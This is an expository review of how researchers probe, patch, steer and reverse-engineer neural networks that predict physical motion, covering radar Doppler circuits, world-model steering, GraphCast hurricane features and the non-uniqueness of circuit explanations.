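Researchers can patch an attention head's pattern and its values separately. The pattern is the set of weights the head computes by comparing a query from the position it is updating with a key from every position in the input. The values are the information it averages using those weights. Chen and colleagues patched either the patterns or the values of the circuit's seven heads and ran the rest of the network on the original motion.

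Patching only the patterns gave a deviation of 0.35, compared with 1.31 for only the values, so most of the response to the slowdown passes through the patterns. When the six temporal heads were patched one at a time, five also did better with their patterns than with their values, most clearly heads 6, 7 and 1. On average over 200 windows, head 6 attends mostly to the earliest instants and head 7 to the latest, which are natural endpoints for measuring a change in position. These results are less secure than those for whole components, because patching patterns or values alone mixes activations from two different motions in a way that no ordinary input would.

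Chen and colleagues infer that the network compares positions across time, using shorter intervals for fast motion and longer ones for slow motion. Engineers estimate speeds in a similar way, because slow motion over a short interval is hard to distinguish from measurement error. But that the network adjusts the interval is an interpretation. Nobody has shown that the interval changes with the man's speed, and the average patterns can't show it.

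The proposal also has trouble explaining the patching result. Suppose the man approaches at 1 metre per second and the heads compare positions 0.1 seconds apart, which differ by 10 centimetres. After he slows to 0.3 metres per second, the heads switch to a gap of 0.3 seconds. If only the patterns come from the slower walk, the network compares positions 0.3 seconds apart on the original walk. The difference grows to 30 centimetres, although the predicted frequency should fall to 0.3 of its original value. If the network divides by the gap, it still gets 1 metre per second, and the frequency doesn't change.

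The comparison might instead happen while the head forms its attention pattern. Queries and keys both depend on position, so the attention weight between two instants can depend on how far the man moved between them. The pattern would then carry information about velocity, and patching it alone could lower the predicted frequency. A simple test would be to fit a velocity probe to the attention weights.

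*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of generated video, suggests that this part of the mechanism could differ between trained networks. The researchers trained a 488-million-weight model on videos of a mass on a spring, in which red masses always oscillated slowly and blue ones quickly. Given a red mass that was oscillating quickly, the model often continued the video with slow motion. Patching in activations from a matching video of a blue mass restored the fast oscillation, as measured in the finished video. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, putting back the original keys then reduced the recovery by a median of 0.92, while putting back the original queries or values hardly changed it. However, the responsible parts varied across three training runs. In one run, a single head's keys nearly reproduced the effect of all the keys and values,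 while in another the most effective intervention strengthened a single head's values. *LAWFUL* examined only one trained copy of ST (Flat), so the pattern-based mechanism it reports may not hold for the other copies.

### Reversed motion and the limits of the radar

The range of ±1.16 is set by what this radar can measure, and the Doppler law itself holds far beyond it. *MoCap2Radar*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that the radar has a Doppler bandwidth of 100 Hz, which corresponds to about 2.6 metres per second at 5.8 GHz. The highest speed in the training data, averaged over the body, was 2.24 metres per second, and 2.6/2.24 is about 1.16.

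Almost all the altered motions therefore have speeds within the range of the training data. They are still out of distribution, because they combine a posture and a stepping rhythm with a speed that doesn't fit them. A network that follows the law here is relying on more than how people normally walk, but the test provides little evidence about higher speeds. When Chen and colleagues extended the range to ±2, both the network and the circuit stopped following the law closely. They point out that this could be due to the radar's limit, the limits of the training data, or both.

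Within ±1.16, the network's slopes stay close to the law's, including for reversed motion. The circuit follows the law most closely between 0 and 1, but for negative factors it starts to fail earlier than the network does. Chen and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuit may help reverse the sign. This would make sense if the search used only positive factors, because those components would then have had no effect.

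The network's good slopes for reversed motion seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that ST (Flat) reversed the sign of the frequency in only about 70 per cent of windows. But the sign score, the share of windows whose sign reverses, counts every window equally, while the slope depends mostly on windows with large frequencies. Suppose the original predictions for four windows are 30, 20, 1 and −1 Hz, and the predictions for reversed motion are −30, −20, 1 and −1 Hz. The sign changes in only half of the windows, so the sign score is 0.5, but the slope is −0.997, close to the ideal −1.

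Errors can also cancel in the slope, so a slope close to −1 isn't enough to show that the network handles reversed motion well. If the network predicts 20 Hz for two windows and then −35 and −5 Hz for the reversed motion, the slope is exactly −1 although both reversed predictions are wrong by 15 Hz. This may be happening in ST (Flat), since its reversed FVA was only 0.66. *LAWFUL* split the recordings into training and validation data differently from the earlier study, so its network may differ somewhat from the six in that study.

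### Sideways motion

The Doppler law also implies that sideways motion shouldn't affect the frequency. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed all motion towards or away from the radar and scaled only the sideways part. The network's slopes stayed close to zero, as the law requires. With no motion at all, the network correctly predicted a frequency of zero, while the circuit's prediction was slightly off.

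The slope is a weak measure for this purpose. Suppose a man walks straight across the line of sight and the network wrongly predicts a shift of 20 Hz for the sideways motion. The predicted frequency for the original motion should be close to zero in that window, so the window has almost no weight in the slope and the mistake hardly affects it. Sideways motion is fastest in these windows. The average size of the predicted frequencies would show such mistakes much more clearly.

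### What the circuit depends on

The output test had a larger role here than in most studies of network internals, because patching was used to explain the number it produced, M. Without M, there would have been no way to tell which components matter for Doppler consistency rather than for accuracy in general. But the search for the circuit also misses errors that M does not detect. It would find a "Doppler" circuit even in a network that halved every frequency. M also uses only the centroid, so the circuit may leave out components that produce the finer structure of the spectrum, such as the separate echoes of the arms and legs.

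A researcher has to supply the law in advance, and so far Chen and colleagues have applied the method to one linear law in one small network. The method can't show whether the network uses a different rule that passes the same test, such as following only the torso's velocity, because they again scaled the whole body's velocity at once. If they slowed only one arm, the search might find a different circuit.

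Work on language models suggests that even smaller changes can matter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that small changes to the inputs or settings of a circuit search produced very different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but they worked about equally well on one another's inputs, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed anything different.

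Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's apparent accuracy depends on how finely researchers define it. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The *LAWFUL* circuit consists of whole components, so its 91 per cent might be considerably lower if Chen and colleagues had to specify which connections between the nine components carry the velocity.

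## Steering: changing a physical quantity inside the network

Patching can only insert activations that the network has computed for some other input. Steering lets a researcher choose the value. If d is the direction in the activations h that seems to represent a quantity, the simplest edit is

h′ = h + αd

where α sets how far the quantity should move. The network then finishes its prediction from h′.

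A physical law determines how much a network's output should change after an edit, whereas there is no correct amount of extra cheerfulness when researchers steer a language model towards more cheerful text. In the thrown-ball example, lowering program B's stored velocity by 2.5 metres per second lowered the next height by 0.25 metres, as the law requires. The height after a full second should be 2.5 metres lower. Gravity should still slow the ball at the same rate, and a second ball in the scene should move as before. In the radar network, raising the encoded velocity by 0.5 metres per second should raise the predicted frequency by about 19 Hz. That edit would also test the constant in the Doppler formula, which the earlier scores do not.

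### Edits that move a probe but not the prediction

The size of the change means little if the researcher measures it in the wrong place. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Nahid Alam fitted a linear probe to layer 5 of VideoMAE to tell possible videos from impossible ones. Alam then added a multiple of the probe's own coefficient vector, scaled to length 1, to the activations at every position. The probe's average probability that a video was impossible rose from 0.595 to 1 with a multiplier of 5 and fell to almost 0 with a multiplier of −5.

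This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If the probe's score is w·h + b, adding αw/‖w‖ to h raises the score by α‖w‖, whatever w is. A probe trained on random labels would have changed its classifications too. The probe reads layer 5, so edits at layers 6 to 11 could not affect it, yet Alam took their lack of effect as evidence that the relevant representation is at layer 5 and earlier. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are more informative, since the network had to carry them forward to layer 5, but Alam reports no comparison with random vectors. A better test, which Alam leaves to future work, would be whether VideoMAE fills in hidden parts of videos differently after the edit.

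In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) built a simple world called Rayworld, in which two discs drift at constant velocity and an observer sees them through a fan of up to 128 rays. They trained a transformer with about 25 million weights to predict the next frame. They then tried to move one disc to a new position by making the smallest change to the activations that shifted a linear probe's reading to that position. The probe's reading matched the new position exactly, but the predicted frame didn't change.

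They ran the same test on transformers trained on sequences of moves in Othello, where an edit changes the colour of one piece and should change which moves the network considers legal. In one variant, pieces never change colour. To score an edit, they compared its output with the correct outputs for the edited and unedited worlds:

edit index = (d_unedited − d_edited) / (d_unedited + d_edited)

Each d is the distance from the network's output to one of those two correct outputs, measured only over the rays or squares that should change. The index is 1 for a perfect edit and −1 if the output still matches the unedited world. In the table, the probe score is R² for Rayworld and a similar measure for Othello.

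| Network | Linear probe score | Edit index, linear probe | Edit index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, pieces never change colour | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | +0.71 |

The network with the perfect probe score is the hardest to edit. In the game variant it was trained on, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern, so a piece's square determines its colour. The training data contain no examples of what follows when a piece on a given square has the other colour, so training does not require the network to represent colour separately from position.

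The last column comes from a different kind of edit, which uses an inverse map. This is a small neural network that takes the state of the world and produces a full set of activations for one layer, replacing the original set. The inverse map succeeds in Rayworld, where the probe fails, but this doesn't show that the transformer computes with the discs' positions. The map works only from the third of the eight blocks onwards. When Brodjian and colleagues sent the activations from that depth straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame was already visible, so the map probably succeeds by writing part of that frame into the network.

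### One edit, twelve predicted steps

Checking a single frame is also a fairly weak test, because the edit might fade or be overwritten at the next step. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, required one edit to last through a whole predicted future. Their network receives noisy positions and velocities for two discs that can collide, and it carries 192 activations from each time step to the next.

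To find the edit, the researchers ran the network twice on the same history, changing one velocity in the last observation for the second run, and recorded the difference in the activations. From 1,024 such differences, they extracted the four directions that best captured them. A linear formula set how far to move the activations along each direction, based on the current state and the requested change in velocity. During the test, they made the edit once and let the network predict twelve steps without further observations.

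The requested changes were 0.066, 0.132 and 0.264 units of speed. Twelve steps last three units of time, so the largest change should shift a disc by about 0.79 units if it hits nothing, more than the disc's diameter of 0.5. On collision-free trajectories, the edit met all the criteria in 87, 100 and 71 per cent of cases in three networks that the researchers hadn't used to develop the method. Where the discs would have collided or hit a wall, the edit met them in 91, 92 and 97 per cent of cases. The researchers had required at least 80 per cent on both figures in at least two of the three networks. Random edits of the same size failed in all three.

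But the tolerances are wide compared with the edits. On collision-free trajectories, the edited velocity could be wrong by about 0.14 to 0.16 and still pass, and that error is larger than two of the three requested changes. An otherwise perfect network that ignored the request would meet every criterion for those two. If the three sizes were equally common, it would pass 67 per cent of the time, not far below the weakest network's 71 per cent. The same problem probably made the position edits uninformative. Making no edit and making a random edit both passed the basic test, and Liu and Chen rightly refused to count the position edits as a success. A more useful score would be the displacement as a fraction of what the law requires.

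Half of the training examples also contained a sudden change of velocity like the ones in the test, so the network had been trained to handle such changes. The researchers didn't try the four-direction edit on a network trained without them.

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) then found that after one step only 1 to 14 per cent of the change in the activations (measured by its squared length) still lay along the original four directions. When they used the network's local sensitivities to calculate where those directions should have moved, the new directions captured 87 to 97 per cent, and the figure was similar after twelve steps. This must happen for a small enough edit, because any smooth function is nearly linear over short distances and so turns four directions into at most four others. The result shows that these edits were small enough for that approximation to hold. It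 also means that a probe fitted at the moment of the edit could fail to read the velocity one step later, even though the network still carries it.

### Holding a pendulum's energy constant

Steering usually changes a quantity. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, tried to stop one from changing. DreamerV3 is a network that learns to predict what happens next in an environment, and Bao trained it only on video of a frictionless pendulum. Bao then searched its activations for a conserved quantity without using the pendulum's angle, speed or energy. The search covered polynomials with 1,819 terms in twelve combinations of the activations, and favoured those with a low value of

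(variance within a trajectory) / (total variance)

This ratio is 0 for a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. Dividing by the total variance rules out the trivial constant function.

In three trained networks, the best candidate had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true energy. In six untrained networks, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence of learning. In three networks trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy, it was at most 0.09.

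When DreamerV3 predicts many steps ahead without new frames, the quantity C drifts away from its starting value C₀. After every step, Bao pushed the activations z back by

z′ = z − α(C − C₀)∇C / ‖∇C‖²

where ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest. With an α of 0.4, each correction removes roughly 40 per cent of the current drift. The error over 50 predicted frames fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent in the three networks. Holding a random polynomial constant instead raised the error by a median of 54 per cent.

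That control is fairly weak, because real motion doesn't keep a random polynomial constant, and forcing the network to do so will usually make its predictions worse. Even so, in one of the three networks, 3 of the 20 random polynomials did better overall than the energy-like quantity, and the best of them cut the error by 22 per cent. Bao doesn't know why. The energy-like quantity was also fitted and tested on the same 52 trajectories.

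The predictions could improve even if DreamerV3 never uses energy as a separate quantity. A pendulum's energy can't change unless its angle or speed does, so pushing C back towards C₀ probably also corrects the encoded angle and speed. The improvement therefore needn't conflict with the result from Liao and Cao's pendulum network, which encoded energy but apparently didn't use it. To test for steering, a researcher could set C to the value for a larger swing and check whether the predicted pendulum swings exactly that much higher.

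### Sparse autoencoders and a hurricane feature

So far the researcher has chosen the quantity, or at least the kind of quantity, in advance. A sparse autoencoder makes this unnecessary. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them:

h ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … , with at most k of the amounts a₁, a₂, … different from zero

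Researchers then name a feature by finding when it is active. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied the method to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting network. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 512 activations at each of 40,962 points around the globe. The paper's autoencoder had 4,096 features, at most 32 of which could be active at each point.

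Feature 3243 was active mainly in tropical cyclones. Its F1 score for detecting them was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single activation. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers multiplied the feature by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Higher factors gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and lower factors did the opposite.

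They also checked whether the altered hurricanes still obeyed physical laws. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pressure force roughly balances the forces associated with the rotating wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed around it, and f a constant that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the eye of a storm at Ida's latitude, raising the wind from 50 to 55 metres per second requires a pressure gradient about 20 per cent steeper. The edited forecasts kept this balance for moderate changes to the feature, but at a factor of 1.5 the storm grew without limit.

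This is a good test of side effects, but it doesn't test the size of the edit. A feature has no units, so no physical law determines how much a hurricane should deepen when feature 3243 rises by 10 per cent. The balance may also reflect the rest of GraphCast more than the feature. The edit is at the eighth of sixteen layers, and the later layers could restore a realistic relationship between wind and pressure after almost any disturbance. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility themselves.

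*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) added controls and tested seven storms. The researchers reduced a feature associated with rising, stormy air (convection) to its normal level for calm days, which weakened the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa. Doing the same to a feature associated with rotating air near the surface weakened it by 3.0 hPa. Changing unrelated features that were active about as often had an effect below 0.1 hPa, so the result depends on which feature is changed.

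GraphCast tends to make fast-growing storms too weak. Amplifying the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51 per cent when Gu and Last chose the best amplification for each storm after seeing its actual pressure. When they used the other six storms to choose it, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unedited forecast's 6.4 hPa. The rotation feature did much better on the same test, at 2.5 hPa, but adding the average error of the other storms to the forecast gave 2.3 hPa.

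A feature can affect the forecast without having any physical meaning. One was active at the same points of GraphCast's grid whatever the weather, and removing it raised the error in a standard measure of global pressure patterns by 19 per cent. The features also depend on the autoencoder. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer and got a different set of features each time. The best cyclone-tracking feature scored from 0.35 to 0.51. Feature 3243 is therefore a useful direction for steering GraphCast, but probably not a distinct part of the model.

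### Why some networks are easier to steer

Changing one feature strengthened a hurricane in GraphCast, whereas changing the direction of motion encoded in V-JEPA 2 required edits along dozens of dimensions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* draws a similar contrast between V-JEPA 2 and Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of fluids and other continuous materials, in which edits along a few directions correspond to recognizable physical phenomena. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the networks' training data and objectives.

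The training data could well affect how easily a network can be steered. Weather records and fluid simulations contain quantities such as velocity and pressure at every point, while a video network has to infer motion from pixels. But training on fluids doesn't guarantee easy steering. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, edits to a fluid network changed the swirling of the predicted flow by only a few per cent.

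Differences in how researchers scored success may also explain part of the contrast. In GraphCast, any strengthening of a hurricane counted, whereas the V-JEPA 2 edit had to bring a probe's reading close to an exact angle. Editing a few directions might be enough to increase a quantity but not to set it to a precise value. A fair comparison would edit the same quantity in both kinds of network and score the predictions the same way.

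The best evidence for the role of the training task comes from Brodjian and colleagues, who changed the task and kept the rest of the network nearly the same. They argue that a network only has to keep the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. In ordinary Rayworld, the network can predict the next frame by shifting the recent ones, and may never need the discs' positions in two dimensions. So the researchers rendered every frame from a new viewpoint, and the network received that viewpoint only after it had fixed its summary. A summary that works for every viewpoint has to contain something closer to the real positions. With 8 rays, the edit index for the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when they gave the final step access to the whole history, so that the summary no longer had to contain everything.

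### Activations that never occur naturally

Even an edit that changes the prediction by exactly the right amount can mislead. Suppose that a network stores a ball's velocity twice, as a and b, and predicts

next height = height + 0.1a + 0.1 max(0, b − a) − 0.1

For every real throw, a and b are equal, so the third term is zero and the network needs only a. At a height of 1.80 metres and a velocity of 8.5 metres per second, it predicts 2.55 metres. If a researcher raises b alone to 11, the prediction rises to 2.80 metres, which matches the law for a ball moving at 11 metres per second. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network normally relies on b, when the edit only activated a term that is zero for every real throw. Lowering b to 6 would expose the mistake, because the prediction wouldn't change.

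*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a term a hidden pathway and warns that it can undermine claims about how a network works on ordinary inputs. The risk grows with the size of the edit. GraphCast's runaway hurricane is an obvious case, and the feature tied to the model's grid may be a less obvious one. If that feature is always active at the same points, removing it creates a state that the later layers did not receive in training, and the error might rise for that reason alone.

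Straight-line edits are especially risky when the natural activations lie on a curve. In a ring of directions like the one in V-JEPA 2, the straight line from "left" to "right" passes through the centre, which corresponds to no direction. An edit that follows the ring would instead turn the motion gradually from left through up to right. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line edits with ones that follow the curve.

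Random edits of equal size control for the amount of disturbance, but they are often less natural than the edit under test, which can make the tested edit look more specific than it is. Gu and Last therefore also used real features with similar activity as controls. Liu and Chen reduced the risk by building their edits from the differences between two ordinary runs. They could also compare the edited network with one that had observed the new velocity. In their follow-up study, the edit moved the directions to which the network's predictions were most sensitive closer to those of the network that had observed the change.

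## Full reverse engineering, and whether its answers are unique

A successful edit shows that a quantity affects the prediction, but not how the network calculated that quantity or what the later layers do with it. Full reverse engineering tries to recover the whole sequence of steps, which the claim of mirroring requires. Most attempts use small networks and simple tasks so that researchers can list the possible methods in advance.

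### Which method predicts a spring?

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) made an early attempt at reverse engineering on a physical system in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* They trained transformers on the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass bouncing on a spring without friction. The network receives the mass's position x and velocity v at equally spaced times and predicts both at the next one. The acceleration is −ω²x, where ω sets how fast the mass oscillates. Both ω and the time step Δt vary between sequences, so the network has to infer what it needs from the history.

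Under the law, the state s = (x, v) changes at the rate As, where A is a two-by-two matrix containing ω². Kantamneni and colleagues considered three standard numerical methods for calculating the next state.

- The linear multistep method adds up recent states and their rates of change with fixed coefficients: s(n+1) = Σ αⱼ s(n−j) + Σ βⱼ AΔt s(n−j). It needs the quantity AΔt.
- The Taylor expansion uses only the latest state: s(n+1) = [1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …] s(n), cut off after a few terms. It needs the powers of AΔt.
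- The matrix exponential, s(n+1) = exp(AΔt) s(n), is the sum of that whole series. For the frictionless spring, the next position is x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt), with a similar formula for the velocity. It needs the four coefficients in these formulas.

Each method therefore has its own intermediate quantity, and the researchers set four criteria for deciding which one a network uses. A linear probe should recover the quantity. Networks that encode it better should predict better. The quantity should explain most of the variation in some layer's activations. Finally, replacing those activations with ones calculated from the quantity should preserve the prediction, and changing the quantity should change the prediction as the method requires. They applied the criteria to 25 transformers with one to five layers.

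| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Most variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks where replacement beat guessing | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential. The other two methods' scores may be by-products of this, because artificial activations built only from the matrix exponential produced similar scores for those two methods.

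However, the competition was easier than it looks, because the time steps ranged up to a full period of the oscillation. If a mass starts at rest at position 1, it should be at −1 half a period later, but a third-order Taylor expansion gives −3.9. A network that predicted well could hardly have relied on such an expansion, so its outputs were already evidence against that method.

A stronger rival was missing from the list. The positions of a frictionless spring also satisfy

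x(n+1) = 2cos(ωΔt) x(n) − x(n−1)

exactly, whatever the time step, and the same formula works for the velocities. Like program C for the thrown ball, it predicts the position without using a velocity. Its one coefficient is twice an entry of the matrix exponential, so a network using it would encode part of the same intermediate quantity. Changing Δt in that quantity would also change its predictions correctly. To separate the two, a researcher could hold the encoded coefficients fixed and change only the latest velocity. The matrix exponential would then predict a different position, and this formula would not.

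The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. The share of variation explained by the matrix exponential fell from 0.78 to 0.16, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest the network may have used a method they hadn't listed. That possibility limits any approach that starts from a list of candidates, including the later work on Kepler-like and Newton-like transformers.

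### Two ways to add on a clock

Arithmetic gives a clearer example of different computations producing the same answers. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on circles, but they used the circles in two different ways.

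The "Clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two points. This requires multiplying their coordinates, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The "Pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, this fails for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8), for example, have different sums but the same midpoint. The networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

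For inputs a and b, the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w depends on the circle. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were all equal. Both added correctly, and three kinds of evidence told them apart.

- In the Pizza formula, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. The researchers divided the typical spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference by their spread among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with equal attention weights, as the Pizza formula implies, and 0.85 for the standard one.
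- Averaging treats both inputs alike, so a small change to either should affect the score in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent for the network with equal weights and 33 per cent for the standard one.
- When the researchers kept only one circle of the network with equal weights, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, but returned to 91 per cent with three circles.

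The first of these measures uses only the network's outputs. The two networks choose the same answers but score them differently, so they aren't equivalent as black boxes. A test that recorded all the scores would find this difference without examining either network's internals, but recording only the chosen answers would miss it. It is therefore worth checking whether a test discarded part of the output before concluding that outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms.

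Gradually restoring normal attention produced a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock, with some apparent hybrids in between. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and how the rest work is largely unexplained.

Clock and Pizza may also be more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. Reordering the inputs makes the activations of Pizza units look almost identical to those of simpler units. The Clock and Pizza distinction and the shared algorithm can both be correct descriptions, since the distinction concerns how the network combines two points on a circle and the algorithm concerns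 how it combines the results from several circles.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks whose outputs match much more completely. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single image, in this case a skull, shows the network's output at every pixel location.

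One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt it as an ordinary layered network, then trained a copy from random weights to reproduce the skull. The two networks' images look the same.

The researchers saw the difference when they also drew the activation of every internal unit as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves match only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open and close the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the copy such changes distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation "fractured", because it uses separate pieces where one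 would do, and "entangled", because changing one feature disturbs others.

A rotation of the coordinates might reveal the same order in the copy, so the researchers also plotted the main combinations of units and changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the activations. The contrast remained, but they judged it by eye, on three images. The two networks also differ in more than their training goal, because Picbreeder's networks started small and grew.

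A network that makes correct physical predictions could have the same kind of fracture. One set of components might handle a man walking towards the radar and another a man walking away, and the network could still score perfectly on every Doppler test. Such a split might explain why the circuit in *LAWFUL* started to fail earlier than the whole network on reversed motion. Running the circuit search separately on approaching and receding motion would test this.

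### Many explanations of one network

In the Clock, Pizza and skull examples, different networks work differently. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual methods give a single answer even for one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check almost every explanation in which units act as logic gates, such as AND and OR.

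The researchers tried the two common strategies. The first finds a circuit that by itself reproduces the network's behaviour, then assigns a logic gate to each of the circuit's units. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for units where swapping activations between inputs has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. They tested two algorithms this way and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

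As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Part of this multiplicity comes from forcing every unit to be either on or off. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, giving an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It looks like an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5, and like an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5. These labels conflict, but both approximate the correct description, which is that the unit adds its inputs. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small added noise, so there is little data to rule out competing explanations. Neither point explains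 why so many different circuits work.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra unit. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

Single units often don't correspond to single quantities, so researchers also train a map from the activations to new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between two inputs, map the result back to activations, and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

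Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences or digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
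- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The reason is roughly that the activations identify both inputs, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and output activations that produce that answer. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

In experiments that went further than the theorem, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A nonlinear map matched the models almost perfectly to an algorithm for this task, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. On a simpler task, linear maps found the algorithm's quantities well in a small network's early layers but much less well in its third, while nonlinear maps found them in every layer. A claim about where a network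 computes something can therefore depend on the kind of map used.

Philosophers have long discussed "triviality arguments" that almost any complicated system carries out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the theorem as a stronger argument of this kind, because many had expected causal requirements to block such arguments.

But the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it works on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data, the scores were low, presumably because the maps had memorized much of what they needed. Linear maps also gave more sensible results. For a model with 410 million weights, their score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start.

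### Misleading results with linear maps

Restricting researchers to linear maps is therefore an obvious remedy, but it doesn't remove the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three units have the activations x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit evidently carries the number. If x is 1 and a researcher patches in the third unit's activation from an input of 5, the output becomes 5. The researcher could also patch along the diagonal between the first two units, which changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and again makes the output 5. The first unit can't affect the output, and the second is always zero on ordinary inputs. The patch works because it uses the difference in the first unit's activation between the two inputs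 to activate the second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on the same kind of sentence completion. They searched one layer for the direction that had the largest effect when patched. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47 per cent, but by only 14 per cent after they removed the part of the direction that can't influence later layers. Replacing all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. Such directions are probably easy to find, because the layer has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers.

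Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal test also rejects genuine directions. In the copying network, part of the third unit's direction can be combined with the second unit so that their effects on the output cancel. If the researcher removes that part, patching from 5 gives an output of only 1.8. Wu and colleagues add that the GPT-2 patches changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

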